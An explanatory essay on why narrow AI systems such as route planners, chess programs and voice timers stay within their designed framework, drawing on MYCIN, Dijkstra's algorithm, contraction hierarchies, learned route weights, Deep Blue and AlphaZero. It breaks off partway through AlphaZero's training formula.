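# Why route planners, game programs and phone assistants cannot step outside their designed framework

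## What a system's framework is, and what stepping outside it means

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one task, or a short list of related tasks. *Narrow AI & General AI*, a lesson on the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, Complexity Explorer, gives two standard examples, chess programs and satellite navigation. According to the lesson, nobody expects such a program to solve a different task, even a similar one. A narrow system can still be extremely good at its own task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Applying the insight and effort behind Deep Blue to some other task "proved much harder", Shadbolt (2022) writes in *From So Simple a Beginning*.

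A general-purpose model takes the task as part of its input. Today it is usually a language model, like those behind chatbots. Products now often combine narrow and general-purpose systems, because during 2026 the makers of map apps and phone assistants put language models in front of their older components. The component that computes the route is still a narrow system, so "route planner" here means only that component.

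### The four parts of a framework

A narrow system's framework consists of four things its designers fix in advance: what the system can represent, what it can do, what it optimises, and which other programs can read its results.

Representation limits the other three. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used the word "ontology" for the set of entities that a program's variables range over, which is essentially what the program can have information about. Actions are the outputs the system can produce. The objective is the quantity it maximises or minimises. A goal is an outcome that a person wants, which the objective may not express. For example, a commuter may want a calm drive while the route planner minimises travel time.

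| | Route planner | Chess program | Voice timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representation** | Junctions, the stretches of road between them, a cost for each stretch | The pieces on 64 squares, whose turn it is, a few details such as the right to castle | A duration, perhaps a label, the time left |
| **Actions** | Return a connected series of stretches | Choose a legal move | Start, pause or cancel a countdown; sound an alarm |
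| **Objective** | Lowest total cost from start to destination | Best expected result, counting win, draw and loss | For the speech component, the command that best fits the words; the countdown itself optimises nothing |
| **Access** | The map display, and programs that the vendor allows to request routes | The board display or a compatible chess interface | The clock app and the assistant |

Access is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose someone has a cake in the oven and wonders whether there is time to drive to the shop and back. Their phone's timer has the minutes left, and its route planner can compute the driving time. Unless some program can read both numbers, the person has to compare them.

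Programmers can let other software, such as an AI agent, use a narrow program. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, classifies tools that access particular software or stored data as narrow-purpose, and tools that browse the web or control a computer as general-purpose. A route planner that an AI agent can use still returns only routes.

### Search, training and reward

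A designer can write a system's behaviour by hand, or have the system work it out by search or acquire it by training. Search means trying out possible sequences of steps and comparing where they lead. Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that the classic game program consists of a search function, which looks ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function, which scores how good each resulting position is. Alan Turing proposed this arrangement for chess in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it. Route planners also search, through roads instead of moves. Both kinds of program can reach only what their representation of the game or the roads contains.

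A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training automatically adjusts those numbers until the outputs score well on the objective. The training data often pair each input with the right answer, for instance a recording with the command the speaker meant.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. At each step *t* the system observes a state *s*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ, and the environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward *r*ₜ. Through trial and error, training adjusts a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state, to raise the total reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the standard formal description of such a problem, which has five parts, (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, *γ*). *S* is the set of possible states and *A* the set of actions. *P* gives the probability of each next state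 after an action, and *R* gives the reward. *γ* is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, so the total to maximise is *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ and so on.

In this list, *S* corresponds to the framework's representation, *A* to its actions, and *R* (with *γ*) to its objective. Someone has to specify all three before learning can begin. Access has no letter because the formalism describes only a system and its environment. Textbooks often speak of goals here. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, defines the reward signal as what sets the agent's goal. In the terms used above, the reward sets the objective, which may or may not match anyone's goal.

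A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Those words are already in the text, so nobody has to label the right answers. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that this training gives the model an internal representation that is useful for many tasks it wasn't trained on. Developers can then adapt the existing model with further training. They usually have to rebuild a task-specific system from scratch for a new task. Wang and colleagues concede that developers can adapt a task-specific model to a related task with a little new data, but rebuilding tends to be simpler.

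### A general algorithm can produce a narrow system

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind, uses a general algorithm to train a separate instance for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its application to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. All three instances used the same algorithm, the same network design and almost the same settings. Each began with random parameters and trained for 700,000 steps, with 5,000 specialised processors generating practice games in which the program played itself. The chess instance overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours.

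So the same learning algorithm worked for all these games, but each network it produced could play only one. The chess network takes a chess position and outputs probabilities for chess moves and an estimate of the final result. It has no input for a shogi board. People also supplied the rules of each game and the encoding of its positions and moves.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, warns against confusing the process of intelligence, such as the work of researchers creating a chess program, with the resulting program. The two are easy to confuse because they go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that could have been used to learn many other things. A chess program can play well without having those abilities.

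Even when retraining takes only four hours, people have to decide on it, set it up and pay for it, and it doesn't help two players who agree on a new rule halfway through a game. A laboratory with thousands of spare processors could argue, with some justification, that a system it can retrain so quickly is hardly confined.

### Four grades of change

Whether a system "adapts" depends a good deal on what has changed. The mildest change, grade one, is a new case of the same task, such as an address nobody has entered before, an unfamiliar chess position or a timer for 37 minutes. The framework already covers these cases, but they can still be hard, and most of the famous successes of narrow systems are at grade one. Chollet calls the ability to handle them local generalization, or robustness, and describes it as the form of generalization that machine learning has pursued since the 1950s. He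 does not count a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation as generalizing at all, because it faces no uncertainty.

In grade two, a user changes a setting that the designer provided. For example, a driver ticks "avoid tolls", or a cook names a timer. The system's behaviour changes, but only in a way the designer planned.

At grade three, the rules or the objective change. For example, a walker asks for the shadiest route from a planner that has no data on shade, or two chess players agree that stalemate counts as a loss for the stalemated side instead of a draw. Handling either request requires changing part of the framework. Whether a request is grade two or grade three depends on what the designers built, not on how hard the request is. If the vendor adds a "shade" option, the walker's request drops to grade two, but the planner is no better at handling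 other requests its designers didn't anticipate.

Grade four is the use of an existing structure for a purpose nobody planned. Suppose a county wants to know which villages a flood would cut off. The route planner already holds most of the information, since it contains the junctions and roads, but it has no action for listing the places that no open road reaches. An engineer could copy out the road network and write the analysis in a day or so, but then the engineer would have made the grade-four step, not the planner. IBM tried something similar on a large scale with Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and which the company then applied to medicine. By Shadbolt's account, the transfer was very difficult and produced assistants for routine tasks, not the equal of an accomplished physician.

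Chollet defines developer-aware generalization as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before, so anything the developer foresaw and built in doesn't count. By this measure, grades three and four are the real tests, provided that no one rewrites the system.

Some other published scales measure generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a two-way split between narrow and general systems, proposed by Morris and colleagues, with five levels of generality from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who rank agents by how wide a range of tasks they have mastered. A system with a thousand separate built-in skills could rank high on such a scale and still be at grade two.

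A closer relative is the novelty hierarchy from SAIL-ON, an American research programme on systems that meet unexpected changes. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists its levels, which run from new objects, new agents and new actions up to new rules and new goals. The new goals belong to other agents in the environment. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) makes an exception for a change in the tested system's own goal if the domain already has a teammate who changes goals and communicates the change. But designers who include such a teammate have already provided for new goals, so this is a grade-two change. The hierarchy mostly tests whether a system can keep doing its job when the world changes, whereas in grade four the job changes and the world stays the same.

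### MYCIN and the problem of brittleness

Researchers found these limits early in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules. MYCIN, from the 1970s, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results, accepted single words or standard phrases as answers, and recommended a course of antibiotics. McCarthy reported that, when used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and on a par with experts in bacterial disease.

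McCarthy then described what happened if a user told MYCIN that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that, because cholera kills through fluid loss.

MYCIN failed in the cholera case because of what it could represent. It had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. It did not properly represent even patients, since it never compared one with another. A rule could connect a bacterium to a drug, but no variable represented a person becoming dehydrated. Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished, produced a milder failure. The program returned "unrecognized response", so the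 physician knew to look elsewhere. The cholera entry passed every check, so the resulting advice looked like any other.

McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually fail to recognise their own limits. He acknowledged that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense. A physician, for example, would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

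Another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, concerns what would now be a grade-four request. A hospital administrator could not ask MYCIN when a patient was likely to go home, and a doctor could not ask what harm penicillin might do. The experts behind the rules had considered the effects of each treatment, but the rules contained only their conclusions. McCarthy argued that such a rule holds a fact only as part of one specific procedure. He contrasted this with the everyday fact that colliding objects often make a noise, which a person can use to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or explain why there was none.

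Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named two major limitations of large software, the labour of building it and its brittleness when it meets problems its builders did not foresee. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, offered an explanation for the brittleness. Many useful tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules make a program competent at them, but its performance drops sharply when a problem falls outside its knowledge. People also have limits, but they are competent over a much wider range, and their performance declines more gradually beyond it because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can try general electronics, then switching the device off and on, and finally hitting it. A program for diagnosing skin disease has no general knowledge to fall back on, and might conclude that a ten-year-old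 car with reddish spots has measles.

This led them to the Breadth Hypothesis, that intelligent performance often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing analogies from distant fields. They called it a hypothesis because they had less hard evidence for it than for their other main claim, that expertise rests on specific knowledge.

If the trouble is mainly the amount of knowledge, adding facts should eventually help. If it is the form, a thousand more rules like MYCIN's would let a system handle more cases, but it would still fail abruptly outside them. Lenat and Feigenbaum partly granted that form matters. They wanted knowledge stored explicitly because nobody can be sure in advance how a system will need to use it. The flood example suggests that form matters at least as much as amount, since the route planner has nearly all the facts about roads and still can't answer.

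### Obeying code and being confined to a task

An old objection to singling out narrow systems is that every computer does only what its program dictates, so every program is confined. People who make this objection usually cite Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published *Notes by the Translator* on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

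Turing (1950) gave several replies. He allowed that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to credit the Analytical Engine with an ability to learn, but said it did not rule the ability out. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, suitable programming could make it imitate any other machine that works in discrete steps, including one that learns, if such a machine is possible. Turing also reported that machines often surprised him. He argued that people who think machines can't surprise us are assuming that anyone who has a fact in mind sees all its consequences at once. Some people found it paradoxical that a machine with fixed rules could change its rules, and Turing answered that learning changes only less fundamental, more temporary rules. AlphaZero fits this description well, since its parameters change during training while the training procedure stays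 as its programmers wrote it.

These replies show that a program can obey its code and still learn and surprise people, but not that every program can. Lovelace's notes are more helpful on this point than her famous sentence. They compare the Analytical Engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which was designed to tabulate functions of the form *a* + *bx* + *cx*² and so on up to *x*⁶, using repeated differences. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always grow by 2, so a machine that can only add finds the next square by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16. The Difference Engine could only carry out six such additions in a fixed arrangement. The Analytical Engine took its sequence of operations from punched cards, so a new calculation needed new cards but not a new machine.

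Both engines follow their mechanism exactly, but only the Difference Engine is confined to one description of a task. Software can differ in the same way. A language model executes its code as strictly as a kitchen timer program does, but the model's input determines its task, while the timer's task is fixed in its code. The timer remains limited to that task even when it runs on a phone, which is a universal computer and could run almost any program.

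Systems this general still have limits. Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in terms its operations could handle. A language model is also limited by its fixed form of input and output and its fixed training objective.

Turing also suggested a way to give a learning machine new tasks. He noted that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore proposed a second, "unemotional" channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders. The teacher would use rewards to train the machine to obey orders in this language, and could then give it new ones.

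## How route planners work and which requests they cannot express

Satellite positioning and route planning are separate jobs, though people often call a whole navigation app "the GPS". A phone's receiver times radio signals from several satellites and computes its latitude and longitude from them. The satellites send the same signals to everyone and carry no road map. Other software matches the coordinates to a nearby road. The route planner starts from there, and it works just as well without satellites if someone types in both the starting point and the destination.

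### A road map as a graph

The junctions and stretches of road in a route planner form a graph, usually with the junctions as points, called vertices, and the stretches as lines between them, called edges. The cost of an edge is called its weight. Proissl (2023), in *On Hierarchical Search and Preference-Based Routing in Transportation Networks*, defines the cost of a path *p* as the sum of the costs of its edges:

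*c*(*p*) = Σ *c*(*e*), over all edges *e* in *p*

The shortest path is the one with the smallest sum. "Shortest" therefore means cheapest in whatever unit the weights use, most often minutes.

Researchers often test their methods on a map of Western Europe with 18 million vertices and 42.5 million one-way edges. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) reports that the map sorts roads into 13 categories and gives category *i* an average speed of 10*i* kilometres per hour. A kilometre of category 6 road therefore has a weight of one minute. The search uses only these weights, so it cannot distinguish a minute along the seafront from a minute in a tunnel.

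### Dijkstra's algorithm

The standard way to find the shortest path is an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It records the shortest distance found so far from the start to each junction. At every step it picks the junction with the shortest recorded distance that is not yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through that junction gives a shorter route to any of its neighbours. It stops once the distance to the destination is final.

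An example map has four junctions and five one-way roads. Driving from S to A takes 4 minutes, S to B takes 1, B to A takes 2, A to T takes 1 and B to T takes 5. A driver wants to go from S to T.

| Junction settled | Lowest known cost to A | To B | To T |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, at 0 | 4 | 1 | none yet |
| B, at 1 | 3 (through B) | 1 | 6 (through B) |
| A, at 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 (through B and A) |
| T, at 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

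The best route is S-B-A-T, which takes 4 minutes. If roadworks add 3 minutes to the road from B to A, reaching A through B takes 6 minutes. The direct road from S to A is then faster, so the best route becomes S-A-T, which takes 5 minutes. The same few lines of code find both routes, and they can also handle traffic jams, closed roads and a dislike of motorways, as long as someone turns each into edge weights.

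The weights can't be negative, however. The algorithm treats a junction's total weight as final because any detour could only add to it, and a negative weight would break that reasoning. The older Bellman-Ford algorithm accepts negative weights, but if the weights around a loop add up to less than zero, the route with the lowest total circles that loop forever. A planner can therefore give a much-loved coast road a weight of zero, but not a negative weight that would reward driving it.

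### Faster methods and what they hold fixed

Dijkstra's algorithm searches in all directions, including away from the destination. Bast and colleagues report that an average query on the Western European map examined 9.3 million junctions and took 2.2 seconds, which is too slow for a service with millions of users.

A* (pronounced "A star") steers the search towards the destination. It picks the junction *u* with the lowest value of

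dist(*s*, *u*) + π(*u*)

where dist(*s*, *u*) is the lowest known cost from the start *s* to *u*, and π(*u*) is an estimate of the cost from *u* to the destination. To guarantee the right answer, the estimate must never be higher than the true remaining cost. One safe estimate is the straight-line distance divided by the highest speed on the network, but on real roads it is so loose that it saves little or no time. Stored distances to a few landmarks work better. If a junction is 50 minutes from a landmark and the destination is 20 minutes from the same landmark, the junction must be at least 30 minutes from the destination. These estimates stay safe when traffic gets worse, because the true costs only rise. If a road becomes faster than it was when the planner stored the distances, an estimate may be too high and the route may be wrong.

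Route planners that use contraction hierarchies do most of their computation before anyone asks for a route. The program ranks the junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. If the shortest path between two of a junction's neighbours ran through it, the program adds a shortcut, a single edge with the total weight of that path. In the example map, removing B leaves a shortcut from S to A with a weight of 3. To answer a query, the program searches from both ends, moving only towards more important junctions, much as a long drive leads from side streets to motorways and back.

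The shortcut depends on the old weights, though. If the roadworks from B to A begin after the program has computed the shortcut, the planner still counts 3 minutes from S to A and 1 from A to T, for a total of 4. It returns S-B-A-T, which now takes 7 minutes, although S-A-T takes 5. Someone has to repair or recompute the shortcuts before the planner can reliably find the fastest route.

Customizable route planning solves most of this problem by separating the road layout from the weights. Its slow first phase uses only the layout to divide the map into cells with as few roads as possible crossing between them. A much faster second phase, customization, uses a set of weights to compute the lowest total weight for crossing each cell from every entry point to every exit. A query can then use these totals for distant cells instead of searching the roads inside them. Customizable contraction hierarchies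 apply the same separation to shortcuts.

In *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies*, Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on the European map, using travel times as weights. They ran the preparation on several processor cores and the queries on one.

| Method | Preparation | Switching to new weights | One query | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | None | Immediate | 2,359 ms | Nothing, as long as no weight is negative |
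| Contraction hierarchies | 109 s | Repeat the preparation | 0.11 ms | Layout and weights |
| Customizable route planning | 654 s | 1.05 s | 1.65 ms | Layout |
| Customizable contraction hierarchies | 367 s | 0.58 to 1.25 s | 0.30 to 0.14 ms | Layout |

Ordinary contraction hierarchies also rely on some roads being much more important than others. When the weights were distances instead of travel times, motorways lost much of their advantage, so preparation time rose to 726 seconds and query time to 0.87 milliseconds. The same change barely slowed the customizable methods.

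A one-second switch is fast enough for live traffic, but individual preferences are harder to accommodate. Farhan and Koehler (2026), in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing*, point out that customization isn't worthwhile when every query has its own weights, because it typically takes longer than a plain search. In the European figures, the quickest customization on a single core took 4.1 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for one run of Dijkstra's algorithm. Bast and colleagues were more hopeful because graphics processors had cut customization to 36 milliseconds, which they considered fast enough to set the weights for each query. Either way, a vendor needs less computation to offer a few settings that many people share.

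### Weights set by hand and weights learned from drivers

Somebody has to choose a route planner's weights. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives two hand-set formulas from Amap, a Chinese map app owned by Alibaba that uses customizable route planning. The formula for "avoid congestion" adds 14 for each second of travel in current traffic, 1 for each metre, 114 for each traffic light and 646 for each turn, so one turn counts as much as about 46 seconds of travel time. In the formula for the fastest route on empty roads, a turn adds only 46, which is equivalent to about 3 seconds.

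The alternative is to infer the weights from what drivers do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good actions given a reward. For a route planner, the reward of an edge is its weight with a minus sign. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied this method to a road graph with 200 million states, using 110 million recorded trips for training. The program predicts which routes drivers would take under the current weights and compares them with the recorded ones. It then lowers the weights of stretches that drivers used more than predicted and raises the weights of those they used less.

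Predicting the routes quickly is difficult. Considering every possible route gives good results but is slow, while assuming that everyone takes the single best route is fast but works poorly on untidy real behaviour. Google's researchers combined the two in a model that allows for many choices over the first few steps and assumes the best route after that. Using ten steps before the switch gave the highest accuracy, and training ran 70% faster than with the method that considers every route throughout.

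The baseline used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Learned weights raised the share of car trips worldwide where the suggested route exactly matched the driver's from about 43% to 50%, which the researchers report as a 15.9% improvement. The improvement for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1% in nine test areas. Weights learned in one region did worse in others, so the system had partly learned local habits.

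Learning changed only the source of the planner's edge weights. The researchers compute the learned weight of every edge once in advance, store it, build contraction hierarchies on top and run an ordinary graph search. The same weights work for any destination, but this reuse is modest compared with methods that reuse learned values when the preferences change.

Drivers' choices are also imperfect evidence of what they want. Zhao and colleagues say that over 95% of navigation users follow the top recommendation, so a planner that learns from trips partly learns from its own earlier advice. In their own trial, however, users left the top route on 35 to 39% of trips. The trial counted even brief departures, which may explain the discrepancy. Google's trips also came from people with navigation switched on, so they too may partly reflect the planner's earlier advice.

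Later systems have made the weights more personal. *GenMRP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network at Amap that sets the edge weights separately for each request, using the driver's past trips and current conditions. To keep this fast, it works on only about 5% of the road network, chosen for the trip. The neural network's last step prevents negative weights, and Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the route. In a week-long test with 30 million users in each group, the overlap between the route people drove and the closest suggestion rose from 91.10% to 91.64%. The gain is small, but the old system already included many manual rules and a method based on familiar roads. Amap has since fully adopted the new system.

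A learned weight also doesn't explain why drivers choose a route. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most learning methods in this field do not try to interpret their results as the costs a driver perceives. If many drivers avoid a street, its weight rises whether the reason is potholes, a school or a rumour.

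### Requests that fit a sum

| Request | Can a sum of edge weights express it? |
|---|---|
| The fastest or the shortest route | Yes |
| The cheapest taxi ride, at a price per kilometre and per minute plus tolls | Yes |
| A fast route on which each kilometre of main road counts as two extra minutes | Yes |
| Fewer left turns | Yes, after a change to the graph |
| Avoiding icy roads | Yes, if someone supplies data on ice |
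| As little main road as possible in at most 35 minutes | Not with fixed prices for time and main road |
| At most one ferry | Not on an ordinary road graph |
| The best place for two friends to meet | No, because the answer is a place |

Accounting for left turns requires changing the road graph, because the penalty for a turn depends on both the road the driver leaves and the road the driver enters. The usual solution is to make each stretch of road a vertex and each permitted turn an edge. Bast and colleagues report that, for contraction hierarchies on the European map, this change increased storage from 0.60 to 3.14 gibibytes and preparation time from 2 to 23 minutes.

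The 35-minute limit causes a different problem. Suppose there are only three routes. The fast one takes 20 minutes and includes 10 kilometres of main road, the quiet one takes 40 minutes and includes none, and the middle one takes 32 minutes and includes 5. The middle route is the right answer. If each kilometre of main road adds *w* minutes, the totals are 20 + 10*w*, 40 and 32 + 5*w*. The middle route beats the fast one only if *w* is above 2.4 and beats the quiet one only if *w* is below 1.6, so no value of *w* selects it.

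Planners can handle such limits by first finding the Pareto set, which contains every route that no other route beats or equals on all criteria, and then applying the limit. This set can become enormous. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with five criteria, finding the candidate routes this way took almost 16 seconds on average, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the ordinary method. They therefore trained a few extra sets of weights to find promising routes, and a second program to rank whole routes. When the goal was the cheapest taxi ride, five extra sets achieved about 90% of the possible saving. This system can apply a limit to the whole route, but users can choose only preferences that engineers have already defined and trained it to handle.

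Even combinations that look simple can be hard. Bast and colleagues note that when travel times depend on the time of day, adding a constant cost to the travel time makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an exact method that stays fast on all large maps. In practice, however, an approximate method made negligible errors.

### Choosing a place to meet

Two friends leave home at the same time to meet at one of three cafés, and they want the later arrival to be as early as possible.

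| Café | First friend's journey | Second friend's journey | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 7 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

They should choose the second café. If they cared about total travel time instead, the second and third would tie at 15 minutes.

A route planner can already produce every number in the two journey columns. Run from one friend's home until it has settled all three cafés, Dijkstra's algorithm gives that friend's three times, and a second run gives the other's. But the planner's only action is to return a route between two given points, and here the destination is what the friends are asking for. The missing step is short. For starting points *a* and *b*, it chooses the place *p* with the smallest value of

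max(dist(*a*, *p*), dist(*b*, *p*))

A programmer can write this in a few lines using the distances the planner already computes. As in the flood analysis, the programmer then performs the grade-four step, unless another part of the product does the comparing, such as the language model behind Google's Ask Maps.

Researchers have added this step. Bast and colleagues list finding the nearest restaurant and finding the best meeting point for a group of friends as applications of fast route planning. They also describe a way to compute the distances between many starts and many destinations without a separate search for every pair. *A context-based geoprocessing framework for optimizing meetup location of multiple moving objects* (2018) treats finding the meeting point as a separate problem, and computing each person's shortest paths is one key step in solving it. *Nearest-Neighbor Queries in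 Customizable Contraction Hierarchies and Applications* (2021) reports that researchers have extended both customizable methods to many other kinds of query.

### Whether a suitable weight can encode any goal

An engineer can get around these limits for a single trip by choosing different weights. If the engineer sets the weights along any route that doesn't cross itself to zero and all others to one, Dijkstra's algorithm will return that route, whether it is the quiet drive, the scenic drive or any other. But the engineer must already have the route to set these weights, so the planner contributes nothing.

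The objection is more interesting if one set of weights has to serve many trips. Suppose every route from S to T passes through M. A 10-minute ferry and a 20-minute bridge connect S to M, and a 10-minute ferry and a 30-minute bridge connect M to T. A traveller who gets seasick accepts at most one ferry per trip. If this person is going only to M, they should take the ferry. If they are going on to T, they should take the first bridge and then the second ferry, which takes 30 minutes, because the first ferry and then the second bridge would take 40. No fixed set of weights can produce both answers, since the trip to M requires the first ferry to weigh less than the first bridge and the trip to T requires it to weigh more.

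The reason is that any part of a lowest-weight path is itself a lowest-weight path, whereas "at most one ferry" is a condition on the whole trip. Mathematicians call a choice of one route for every pair of places consistent if the part of a chosen route between any two places on it is also the chosen route between them. Even a consistent choice may not come from any set of weights. Cizma (2020), in *Geodesic Geometry on Graphs*, proved that graphs on which every consistent choice comes from some set of weights are very rare. Cizma and Linial (2025), in *On the Number of Path Systems*, then counted the consistent choices on *n* places, which grow roughly as *n* to the power *n*²/2, to measure how far they outnumber the ones that weights can produce. These results cover every conceivable choice, including many that no traveller would want, so we can't infer from them how often weights fail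 to express real preferences.

The engineer's better reply is to change the graph. The engineer makes two copies of the map, one for travellers who haven't yet taken a ferry and one for those who have. Each ferry leads from the first copy to the second, and the second has no ferries. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the 30-minute route on this doubled map, still using only a sum of edge weights. Many other conditions on whole routes, including a stop for petrol, can be handled the same way. The objection is therefore stronger than it first looks, but it succeeds only if somebody redesigns what the planner represents, which is a grade-three change. The map can also grow quickly. Each additional yes-or-no fact about the trip so far doubles it, so ten of them turn the 18 million vertices of Western Europe into more than 18 billion.

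A route planner also cannot use facts that are missing from its data. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) describes a planner built to use more of them. It combines road-weather, traffic and road-event data from Finland's network of 1,814 roadside sensor stations with profiles of drivers' preferences, then runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the result. The routes seemed to suit the example drivers, but the developers had not yet collected data on real drivers' preferences.

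Learning can sometimes fill a gap that nobody has noticed. In Nottingham, Google's map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, so the hand-tuned planner sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Enough people drove through the gate that the learned weights cancelled the penalty for using the road. But the correction was only a lower weight on one stretch of road. If someone began locking the gate at night, the weight would stay low until engineers corrected the data or trained the system on newer trips.

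## How board-game programs are tied to one set of rules

A route planner starts with a map of every junction. Chess has far too many positions to map in advance, so a chess program generates them as it searches, by applying the game's rules. Deep Blue and AlphaZero evaluate those positions in very different ways, but people supplied the rules to both.

### Deep Blue's mostly handmade evaluation

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a 30-processor computer that directed 480 chess chips. Each chip worked out the possible moves with an 8 × 8 array of circuits that matched the squares of a chessboard. Rules such as how a knight moves were therefore built into the wiring.

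The chip scored a position by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns. Some were simple, such as a particular piece on a particular square. Others combined several facts. For rooks on a file (a column of the board), for example, the chip checked whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, which of four ways the opponent blocked or guarded it, whether the rook's own side had a pawn there, whether zero, one or two rooks stood clear of their own pawns, and which of four distances separated the file from the edge. These give 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, each with its own table entry. If a pawn in front of a rook could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an unblocked file, a detail that Campbell and colleagues call critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

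People devised the patterns Deep Blue used to evaluate chess positions and set most of their values. After Kasparov won the first match in 1996, the team spent most of its time on the evaluation, adding patterns to fix specific weaknesses and designing a new chip to hold them. The team could adjust the values, but it could not add patterns to a finished chip. It had already had this problem with an earlier machine, whose hardware couldn't recognise a common type of ending that tends to be drawn. The team patched this in software, which slowed the machine down and caused errors in the search.

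Suppose two players agree that a player who is stalemated, with no legal move but not in check, loses instead of drawing. Deep Blue stored databases that marked endings with five or fewer pieces as lost or not lost, and its chips recognised certain drawn endings, including some with a king and pawn against a king. Many of those are draws only because of stalemate. To play by the new rule, the team would have had to correct the databases, the chips and the search.

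### How AlphaZero chooses a move and learns from it

AlphaZero has no handmade list of patterns. Its neural network takes a position *s* and returns a probability for each move and a single value:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

The value *v* estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

The input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 × 8. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark where each side's six kinds of piece stand, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The remaining seven grids hold the colour to move, the move count, each side's castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which is included because of chess's 50-move drawing rule.

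The program's output is a fixed list of 4,672 possible moves. For each of the 64 squares, the list has 56 entries for moving a piece up to seven squares in any of eight directions, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

AlphaZero then looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

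*Q*(*a*) + *C* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions reached so far through move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *N* is the total for all moves from that position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives *C* as 1.25 + ln((*N* + 19,653)/19,652), which rises only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

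For example, suppose the search has tried move A 49 times and move B 15 times. A averages 0.60 and B 0.58, where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. The network gave A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The second part of the formula adds about 0.14 to A and 0.19 to B, for totals of 0.74 and 0.77. The next simulation therefore tries B, although A has the better average.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often in its simulations. During training, it runs 800 simulations per move and sometimes plays moves it has tried less often, for variety.

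Each finished practice game provides training data. Let *z* be the result and π(*a*) the share of simulations that tried move *a*. Training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

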